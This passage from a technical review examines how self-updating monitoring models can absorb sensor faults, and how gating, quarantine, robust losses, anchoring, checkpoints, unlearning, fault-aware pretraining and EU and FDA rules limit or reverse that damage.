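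On several ships, the measured temperatures suddenly changed relative to the model's predictions. In one example, the residuals had been centred on 0 and then stayed around −7, as they would if a sensor had started to read 7 degrees low. The cause was maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled, so the sensors were right and the model was out of date.

The researchers used duration to separate such changes from overheating. Overheating develops within hours, whereas they counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for more than a day. Their version of CUSUM calculates, for each possible starting time,

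√n · (average residual since then)

where n is the number of readings since that time. A shift of 7 degrees over one day gets the same score as a shift of 1 degree over 49 days. Once the total score across the sensors passes a threshold, the software takes the average residual over a period after the change and subtracts it from later residuals. The model itself doesn't change. A second version updates the correction continuously with a moving average. Both leave out the most recent readings, so that a motor that has just started to overheat doesn't become part of its own baseline.

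Tveten and Stakkeland tested the monitors by adding 1,000 simulated overheating events to the data for each condition. They also reversed the recorded shifts to simulate motors that suddenly ran hotter.

| Motors after the shift | Correction | False alarms | Missed events | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler (recorded) | None | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
| Cooler (recorded) | CUSUM | 9 | 30 | 56 minutes |
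| Cooler (recorded) | Moving average | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| Hotter (simulated) | None | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| Hotter (simulated) | CUSUM | 10 | 95 | 42 minutes |
| Hotter (simulated) | Moving average | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |

After a motor became cooler, the uncorrected model predicted temperatures that were too high, so a winding had to overheat more before it looked abnormal. After a motor became hotter, the uncorrected monitor raised false alarms. Correcting it removed most of these but increased the number of missed events, probably because the raised residuals had put every real event closer to triggering an alarm. A fixed limit of 130 °C caught every event in all conditions, but its median warning was only 15 minutes.

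Duration worked here because the simulated events were fast, with the temperature rising by 0.62 °C a minute. If a motor overheated slowly over several weeks, the software could absorb the overheating into its correction. Duration also does little to separate sensor faults from real changes, since both can last for years, as the wind-turbine sensor faults did. If a winding sensor really had started to read 7 degrees low, the software could have made the same correction, and after the repair the residual would have jumped by 7 degrees in the other direction.

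A change in the cooling should affect all six temperatures on a motor, while a single sensor fault affects one. The correction doesn't use this difference, and adding up the scores hides it, so it would be worth comparing the sensors before applying a correction.

### Adapting to the controls but not to the sensors

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) presents TARD, a method that prevents sensor readings from influencing adaptation. TARD divides the inputs into control variables, such as how much air and water enter a plant, and sensor measurements, such as the resulting pressures. A neural network, trained on normal operation and then frozen, reconstructs the measurements. A second, small network uses only the control variables to correct the reconstruction for new operating conditions, and re-estimates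 its normalisation statistics from each new batch.

If an operator doubles the water flow, the correction can change, which changes the expected pressures. If a pressure changes but the controls don't, the correction doesn't change either, so the residual remains visible. AdaBN, the ordinary way to re-estimate normalisation statistics, also uses the pressures, so it can adapt to the fault.

Sun and Fink tested this on two facilities that pump mixtures of air and liquids through pipes. The table shows F1 scores for four of the nine faults.

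| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked air line | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Blocked separator input | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the air leak, AdaBN did worse than no adaptation, which could happen if it had learned part of the fault as normal. Only some of TARD's gains come from better separating faulty readings from normal ones. AUC measures how well a method ranks faulty readings above normal ones, regardless of the alarm threshold. For the blocked air line, AUC was 0.61 both with TARD and without adaptation, so TARD's higher F1 score there probably reflects a better-placed threshold. For the diverted flow, AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.78, so TARD did separate the readings better.

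These faults were in the plant, not in its sensors. A faulty pressure sensor should also leave a residual, since it can't influence the correction. But TARD would not distinguish it from a real blockage, which also changes a pressure without changing the controls. The control variables also come from sensors, which in the first facility are two flow meters. If one of these drifted, TARD would adapt to a change in operation that never happened. TARD also can't follow changes that don't appear in the controls, so the new cooling on the ships would have left a permanent residual.

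An older patent has a similar weakness. *Adaptive modeling of changed states in predictive condition monitoring*, filed in 2001, describes a monitor that can retrain when a control variable leaves its usual range, and acknowledges that this gives up the ability to detect abnormal values of that variable. Its main rule instead uses an average similarity between all readings and the model's estimates, where 1 is a perfect match:

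1. If the average suddenly leaves its normal range, the monitor assumes that the machine is changing state and can suspend its alarms.
2. It waits until the average has settled, for example until five successive values are close together.
3. If the settled average is below a limit such as 0.90, it adds the new readings to its examples of normal operation.
4. If the average doesn't settle in time, it treats the change as a fault and turns the alarms back on.

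The monitor can calculate a sensor's similarity by dividing the smaller of its reading and its estimate by the larger. If one of 20 sensors reads 25 when its estimate is 20, its similarity is 0.8, but the average falls only to 0.99 if the others match their estimates. The monitor can then report that sensor without learning from it. If all 20 similarities fall to 0.8, so does the average, and the monitor learns the new state.

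The rule distinguishes a fault from a new state by how many sensors change and whether their readings settle. A faulty power supply that shifted every reading by a constant amount would meet both criteria for a new state, so the system would treat the shifted readings as normal.

### How a Kalman filter divides a fault

A Kalman filter can estimate the true temperature and the sensor's offset at the same time, which seems to solve the problem. But the filter still needs a rule for dividing the residual between them, and that rule comes from its settings. If V_x and V_b are the variances that the engineer expects for changes in temperature and offset, and other noise is negligible, the temperature's share of a residual r is

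r · V_x / (V_x + V_b)

With equal variances, the filter divides the residual of 5 into a temperature rise of 2.5 and an offset of 2.5. If only the sensor has failed, both estimates are wrong, but together they match the reading exactly, so the next reading leaves no residual to correct them.

The same thing happens among the parts of a machine, and engineers who monitor jet engines call it smearing. In *Comparison of adaptive filters for gas turbine performance monitoring*, Borguet and Léonard (2009) simulated an engine with seven sensors and used a Kalman filter to estimate eleven quantities, such as the efficiency of each compressor. The filter assumed slow wear. When they simulated sudden damage to the fan and the low-pressure compressor, the filter wrongly attributed some of it to other parts, including the high-pressure compressor and a turbine, over several hundred seconds.

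They tried two remedies. One lets the estimates change faster when the residuals are larger than expected. The other, a generalised likelihood ratio test, checks whether a sudden jump at some recent moment would explain the residuals better, and estimates when the jump happened and how large it was. In 14 simulated cases of sudden damage on top of gradual wear, the ordinary filter's final estimates were accurate enough in 6, while each improved filter succeeded in 13. All three failed on the same turbine fault, because the seven sensors didn't provide enough information to distinguish it from other turbine faults.

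Borguet and Léonard left sensor faults out of their study. Their filter can adjust only its estimate of the engine's condition, so it would have to attribute a biased thermometer's error to engine damage. Adding an offset for each sensor would mean estimating 18 quantities from seven readings. A faster filter can detect a sudden change sooner, but it can't determine whether the sensor or the engine changed if either could have produced the same readings.

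### The cost of each mistake

A system that mistakes a sensor fault for a real change fits its model to bad readings. If it mistakes a real change for a fault, it discards good readings, keeps an outdated model, and may ignore damage to the machine. Without better evidence, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

If p is the probability that the sensor is at fault, L the cost of learning from a faulty sensor and D the cost of discarding a real change, it is better to keep the readings out of training when

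p > D / (L + D)

Suppose that learning the tank thermometer's fault would do 20 units of harm, because the model would have to relearn after the repair, and that ignoring a real change would do 5. The system should then learn from the reading only if the chance of a fault is below 20%. At the earlier estimate of 10%, it should learn. If the log shows that a technician replaced the thermometer yesterday, the chance might rise to 50%, and the system should wait.

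The alarm needs a different limit from the one used for training. If missing a tank that is really overheating would cost 1,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs 5, ignoring the reading makes sense only if the chance of a sensor fault is above 99.5%. At 50%, the reading is too doubtful to train on but should still trigger an inspection, so a system that uses one test for both decisions will get one of them wrong.

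## Limiting what a fault can teach a deployed system

A system can limit what it learns from a fault even when nobody can yet tell whether the sensor or the world has changed. Software can hold back a doubtful reading before an update, or limit how far the reading moves the parameters during the update. Engineers can undo the learning afterwards if they kept the right records.

Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a water tank and uses the tank's thermometer readings as its training targets. Once a day, the model moves its intercept by 5% of the residual. On day 10 the thermometer starts to read 5 °C too high. A technician finds the fault on day 40, before that day's update. By then the model has trained on 30 faulty readings, and its predictions are 5 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) = 3.9 °C too high.

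### Gating and quarantine

A gate can accept or reject a reading based on the sensor's condition or the size of the residual. Evidence of the sensor's condition includes its supply voltage, its self-test results and its agreement with a duplicate sensor. A gate that checked supply voltage could have rejected readings from the accelerometer that became noisy below 5 volts, based on voltage alone. Such a gate also accepts real changes, since warmer water doesn't lower a thermometer's supply voltage. But many faults, often including slow drift, don't show up in these signals.

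A residual gate needs no extra hardware, but it relies on the model it is meant to protect. In the moving-baseline example, the gate lets the drift through until the baseline is 8.1 too high. After the repair, every correct reading has a residual of about −8, so the gate rejects the only readings that could correct the baseline. Anyone who uses a residual gate therefore has to reset or recalibrate the model after replacing a sensor, much as Isuzu's procedure does for the air-flow value.

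The limit can also become too strict if software recalculates it from the readings it accepts. If a gate rejects readings more than two standard deviations from the prediction, the good readings that remain have a standard deviation only 0.88 times the original. Recalculating from them would lower the limit from 2 to 1.76 original standard deviations and reject 8% of good readings instead of 5%. The next recalculation would lower it again. It is safer to estimate the limit once, from data that somebody has checked.

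In a quarantine, the software stores each reading and trains on it only after a delay, so the reading can be discarded if a fault is found in the meantime. In the tank, a 7-day quarantine would have kept the last 7 faulty readings out of the model but not the other 23, and the model's error on day 40 would have been 3.5 °C instead of 3.9 °C. A 30-day quarantine would have kept out all 30. The delay therefore has to be at least as long as faults usually go unnoticed, and some of the wind-turbine faults lasted for years.

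A quarantine also delays the model's learning about real changes. If the tank really warms by 0.02 °C a day, the model lags 0.4 °C behind even without a quarantine, and a 30-day quarantine adds another 0.6 °C. Waiting doesn't make a reading more reliable, so a quarantine is worth the delay only if a check, such as a calibration, takes place before the readings leave it.

### Huber loss and clipped steps

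Some faulty readings will pass any gate. A robust loss limits how much each of them can do. The Huber loss, a standard choice, treats small residuals like the squared loss and large ones more gently:

L(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ

L(e) = δ(|e| − ½δ) if |e| > δ

The slope of the Huber loss, which determines the size of the update, equals the residual e when e is between −δ and δ, and stays at −δ or δ outside that range. With δ = 3, a residual of 50 has a loss of 145.5 and a slope of 3, compared with 1,250 and 50 under the squared loss e²/2. If 99 thermometer readings are 20 °C and one is 70 °C, the estimate that minimizes the total squared loss is the mean, 20.5 °C, while the one that minimizes the total Huber loss is 20.03 °C.

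This works for outliers in the targets. An outlier in the input also multiplies the update, and the Huber loss leaves that factor alone. Clipping limits the whole step instead. If g is the vector of changes that the update would make before multiplication by the step size, the software replaces it with

g · min(1, G/‖g‖)

so its length never exceeds G. The table applies both methods to the line y = 2z, with a step size of 0.01, δ = 3 and G = 3. The true input and target are both 0, and one of them reads 50.

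| Faulty reading | Squared loss | Huber loss | Squared loss, clipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reads 50 | Intercept rises by 0.5 | Intercept rises by 0.03 | Intercept rises by 0.03 |
| Input reads 50 | Slope falls by 50 | Slope falls by 1.5 | Slope falls by 0.03 |

Even with the Huber loss, a single input spike lowers the slope from 2 to 0.5. Clipping therefore matters more than the Huber loss for sensors that supply inputs.

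Neither method stops the baseline from following slow drift. A drift of 0.1 per step left the moving baseline with a residual of 2, which is below δ, so the Huber update is the same as the ordinary one. With a step size of 0.05, both methods let the baseline move by up to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per step, so it can follow any slower drift however far the sensor moves. A dead zone has the opposite weakness, since it ignores small residuals and learns from large ones.

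The two methods mainly slow the model's adaptation to a sudden, lasting offset. When the sensor jumped by 5, the ordinary baseline needed 10 readings to bring the residual below the alarm limit of 3, compared with 14 under either method. For a jump of 50, the ordinary baseline needed 55 readings, compared with 314 under either method, which could give a technician several more days to respond to the alarm. But if nobody responds and the model absorbs the whole offset, the cap makes its return equally slow after the sensor is repaired.

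### Restricting what can learn

A limit on each step doesn't limit the sum of many steps, so slow drift calls for a limit on the total change. If the tank model could never move its intercept more than 2 °C from the last value a technician had confirmed, the fault could teach it an error of at most 2 °C, however long the fault lasted. Projection limits an adaptive controller's parameters in the same way. The drawback is that somebody has to confirm a new value when the tank itself changes by more than 2 °C.

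Larger models offer another option, which is to fix most of the parameters and let only a small part learn. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tried this on monitors for robot arms. The arms run large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and the monitor predicts during each attempt whether it will fail. Its hidden layers stay as they were at installation. After each attempt, the software refits only the last layer, a list of 130 numbers θ that converts the internal signals into a risk score. It chooses the θ that minimises

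Σₖ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ·Eₖ(θ) + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

where e is the number of the latest attempt, Eₖ is the mean squared error on attempt k, ρ is a forgetting factor of 0.999, and θ₀ is the original last layer. A very small extra penalty keeps the calculation stable. The second term is an anchor that pulls θ back towards θ₀.

For a last layer with one constant input and almost no forgetting, the original value makes up a/(n + a) of the new one after n attempts, where a is the strength of the anchor. With a = 10, that share is half after 10 attempts and a tenth after 90, so the anchor resists a short fault much better than a long one.

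Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failing attempt received a higher peak score than a successful attempt at the same task. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | Frozen monitor | Last layer updated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ten long tasks | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Simulation, ten kitchen tasks | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, seven published kinds of change | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, design tasks with new starting positions | 0.72 | 0.75 |
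| Simulation, design tasks with another robot policy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Recorded real arms, before any change | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Recorded real arms, after a change | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Updating the monitor helped after a change and hurt when nothing had changed. On the real arms, the advantage took time to appear. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten attempts after a change, but in attempts 21 to 30 the updated one scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. The gains in simulation were small, and on the ten long tasks, the researchers' main test, the 95% interval for the gain just reached zero. Simpler monitors sometimes did better. One that used no labels and only measured how unusual the internal signals looked scored 0.81 on the kitchen tasks.

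The changes on the real arms were switches to another task or another version of the robot's policy, so those results don't directly show the effect of sensor faults. The simulations are more relevant. In four of them the camera was moved by a few centimetres and degrees, which resembles a sensor bias, and the updated monitor scored between 0.006 lower and 0.066 higher than the frozen one. Under simulated sensor noise, it scored 0.032 higher. The streams also returned to normal conditions once, as they would after a repair. What the updated monitor had learned in the meantime did it little harm, as it then scored between 0.002 lower and 0.094 higher than the frozen one.

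That good result depends on correct labels. Every attempt ended with a reliable record of success or failure, and a sensor fault that corrupted this record would train the monitor on wrong labels. Jadhav and colleagues tested the effect of wrong, late and missing labels. The table shows the change in the updated monitor's score.

| Labels | Five simulated tests | Recorded real arms |
|---|---|---|
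| 20% reversed at random | −0.006 to −0.038 | −0.036 |
| All five attempts late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |
| Half missing at random | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |

In simulation, where labels were plentiful, wrong labels did more harm than late ones, which favors quarantine. On the real arms, which had only a few dozen attempts after each change, losing half the labels did more harm than having a fifth of them wrong. When data are scarce, a strict gate can therefore do more damage than the errors it removes. These errors were random, though, and errors from a lasting fault would probably do more harm than the same number of random ones.

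The study is weaker evidence that restricting updates makes learning safer, because even a monitor that updated its whole network changed its hidden layers by only 0.2 to 2.8% over a stream. The comparison does support that the last layer alone can learn enough to be useful. A stronger anchor also reduces the benefit of learning, since raising a from 10 to 100 lowered the average gain on the real arms from 0.12 to 0.04.

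### Records that make a fault reversible

Gates and limits leave some faults undetected for weeks. For the tank on day 40, what engineers can still undo depends almost entirely on what they stored before the fault began.

A trusted test set is a collection of examples recorded with checked sensors, which the model never trains on. Suppose technicians made one for the tank with a calibrated reference thermometer, and the software saved a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model, every seventh evening. Testing the saved copies on day 40 would give:

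| Checkpoint | Faulty readings learned | Error on the trusted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 0 | 0 °C |
| Day 14 | 5 | 1.1 °C |
| Day 21 | 12 | 2.3 °C |
| Day 28 | 19 | 3.1 °C |
| Day 35 | 26 | 3.7 °C |
| Day 39, in use | 30 | 3.9 °C |

The table shows that the damage began between day 7 and day 14, and it identifies the last sound version. Running the same test every week would have revealed the problem on day 14. But a test set becomes outdated when the conditions it was recorded in change. If the tank really does run 1 °C warmer now than when the technicians recorded the examples, a model that has correctly learned this will appear to be off by 1 °C.

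A frozen copy of the original model can be used to raise an alarm sooner. The software runs it beside the learning model and compares their predictions, which differ only because of what the learning model has learned since installation. If the alarm is set to sound when they differ by more than 2 °C, it sounds on the evening of day 19, three weeks before the technician found the fault. Real changes would also set it off, so the alarm is a reason to inspect the sensor rather than to discard the learned model.

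The software should not choose whichever of the two models has the smaller residual, because the residuals are measured against the faulty thermometer. The frozen model is 5 °C off that thermometer's readings, and the learning model gets closer to them every day, so the software would select the corrupted model from day 11 onwards.

The next table shows what engineers can recover on day 40 with different records.

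| Records kept | What they can recover |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing directly. After the repair, the error takes 41 days to fall below 0.5 °C |
| Original model | A sound model that lacks everything learned since installation |
| Weekly checkpoints | Any saved version, with no direct evidence of which ones are sound |
| Checkpoints and a trusted test set | The version from day 7 |
| The same, plus a log of all readings | The version from day 7, retrained on the good readings of days 8 and 9 |
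| The same, plus proof that the offset was always 5 °C | A model retrained on every day, with 5 °C subtracted from the faulty readings |

Returning to a saved version, called rollback, removes real knowledge along with the fault, because the day 7 version contains nothing about what the tank did between day 10 and day 39. If the fault had affected one of several input sensors, engineers could recover more of that period by replaying the data with only the faulty sensor's readings marked as missing.

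Records also need to be kept for longer than the fault lasts. A device that keeps its four latest weekly checkpoints would have those from days 14, 21, 28 and 35, all contaminated. A 14-day log would contain only faulty readings. Storage need not be an obstacle for small learners. The robot monitor's state takes up 1 megabyte, so a year of daily copies would take up less than 400 megabytes.

A rollback is incomplete if it restores only the parameters. The replay memory may still contain faulty examples, and training on them would reintroduce the error. If a faulty reading set the maximum used for scaling to 215 °C, that stored value would still compress every good reading. An averaged teacher, the matrix P in recursive least squares and the alarm limits can also retain the effects of a fault, so a checkpoint should include everything the software updates.

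When a sensor drifts slowly, all the data since its last successful calibration are suspect. Engineers then have to choose between keeping months of slightly wrong data and having no data for that period.

### Removing faulty readings without retraining

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without repeating all the training. For simple models, this can be exact. In the tank, each reading enters the intercept with a weight of 0.05, and that weight shrinks by 5% with every later update. The offset therefore added

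5 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁹) = 3.9 °C

An engineer who knows the offset was 5 °C throughout can subtract 3.9 from the intercept, which makes the model as good as if the thermometer had never failed.

The last layer of the robot monitor is similar in that its solution depends on two running sums, to which each attempt adds a separate contribution. If the software logged those contributions, an engineer could subtract the ones from a faulty period, after discounting them for age, and solve for θ again. The engineer would also need to restore the running statistics that rescale the monitor's inputs. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor stores no past attempts, so it doesn't support this correction as built.

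The effect of a fault can't be subtracted so simply from a deep network. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so a faulty reading on day 10 also changes what the model learns from a good one on day 50. The exact remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint made before the fault. Splitting the data among several networks and combining their predictions reduces the computation this takes, because only the networks that trained on faulty data need retraining. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters instead, as ErrorEraser does with its dummy class. Engineers then have to check on trusted data that the error is gone.

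Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy, where the operator knows which records a person wants deleted. With a sensor fault, finding the records is often the harder part. Unlearning also can't undo the fault's physical effects. If the tank model controlled the heater, its errors changed the temperatures that every other sensor recorded, and those recordings are accurate but describe a badly controlled tank.

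### Training for faults before deployment

A model that already copes with faults has less need to adapt. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct sensor signals they had deliberately corrupted in software. The data came from a 1963 Corvette that experts drove on two race tracks. Each example contained one second of 11 signals, such as engine speed, steering angle and acceleration, each sampled 20 times a second.

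The software damaged about 10% of the values in each example, usually in stretches about as long as the whole second. It divided each batch into three parts and used one kind of damage in each:

- It replaced the values with the signal's mean.
- It added a constant offset, drawn at random from between −3 and 3 standard deviations.
- It added random noise with the same variance as the signal.

The researchers trained the network to recover the original values, counting only its errors on the damaged parts. After 600 passes through the data, they froze this network and trained a small second one on top of it to estimate the car's sideways speed.

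They then damaged each signal in turn and compared the new model with two others. One had no such pretraining, and the other had been pretrained for equally long with the usual method, reconstructing only signals replaced by their mean. When a signal was offset by one standard deviation, the new method had the smallest errors on both tracks. It also did well when a signal read twice its true value, a fault that was not in its training. It helped only slightly against noise, and when signals were replaced by their mean, the model pretrained on that fault did better. On undamaged data from the familiar track, the new method did better than the model without pretraining, and on the other track it did equally well.

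Brandt and colleagues argue that within a short window, drift looks much like a constant offset. A frozen network of this kind responds to the sensor's current error, however slowly it grew, whereas the moving baseline missed the error because it grew slowly.

The researchers also tested the method in a modified Lexus that drove itself around a circular course. The network estimated the angle between the direction the car pointed and the direction it moved, and the controller used that estimate to steer. The researchers falsified one wheel-speed signal at a time. With a network trained only on good data, the safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual edge of the track on the second. With the pretrained network, the car stayed on course. But when the fault affected the forward-speed sensor, the pretrained network also made the car unstable.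 Training for faults can't replace a signal if the other sensors don't carry the same information.

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related approach for walking robots and other machines controlled by reinforcement learning, as an alternative to retraining a controller during use once its sensors begin to fail. Neither approach protects a model that keeps learning from faulty targets, because even a network that reconstructs its inputs perfectly will learn whatever the heat meter reports.

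### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act includes a rule on high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include safety components of many regulated products and AI used in certain sensitive areas. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must perform consistently throughout their lives and be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

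For systems that continue to learn in use, the article also requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. The office model would fit this description if its forecasts controlled the boiler. The tank model fits less well because its outputs never affect the thermometer. On a literal reading, the general duty of resilience to faults covers the tank model but the special rule for learning systems doesn't, even though the fault does its lasting damage through learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions.

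The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The wording leaves open whether years of learning could count as such a change.

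The EU now handles machinery, which includes many industrial robots, separately. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For aircraft, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components, but aviation keeps its own approval system. 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covered models that engineers train and freeze before approval, but not online learning.

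The United States has taken a middle course for medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. Such a plan is a good place to require that every update first pass a test on trusted data, which would catch many of the faults that a test on the device's own recent data would miss.

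### What freezing costs

Freezing a model is the surest way to keep faults out of its parameters, but its errors grow as the world changes. The robot monitors are one example, since after a change the frozen one was little better than guessing. Suppose the real tank warms by 0.02 °C a day, and once a year its thermometer reads 5 °C too high for 30 days. Three policies are possible:

| Policy | Average error over a year | Largest error |
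|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and replace it once a year | 3.7 °C | 7.3 °C |
| Update it every day without checks | At most 0.8 °C | About 4 °C |
| Check the sensor every 30 days, then refit on those 30 days | About 0.65 °C | 1.5 °C |

The daily learner always lags the tank's temperature by 0.4 °C. The fault adds another 0.4 °C of error on average, because each faulty reading contributes a total of 5 °C, spread over the following weeks. Freezing the learner for a year would be better only if the tank's temperature changed by less than about 0.9 °C a year.

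Under the last policy, the model is on average 30 days out of date. When a check reveals the fault, engineers discard that month's readings and keep the old model for another month. These figures assume that each check finds the fault and that the fault falls within a single month. If it spanned two, engineers would lose both months' readings. A factory that can't calibrate its sensors that often has a harder choice, which depends on whether its machines change faster than its sensors fail.
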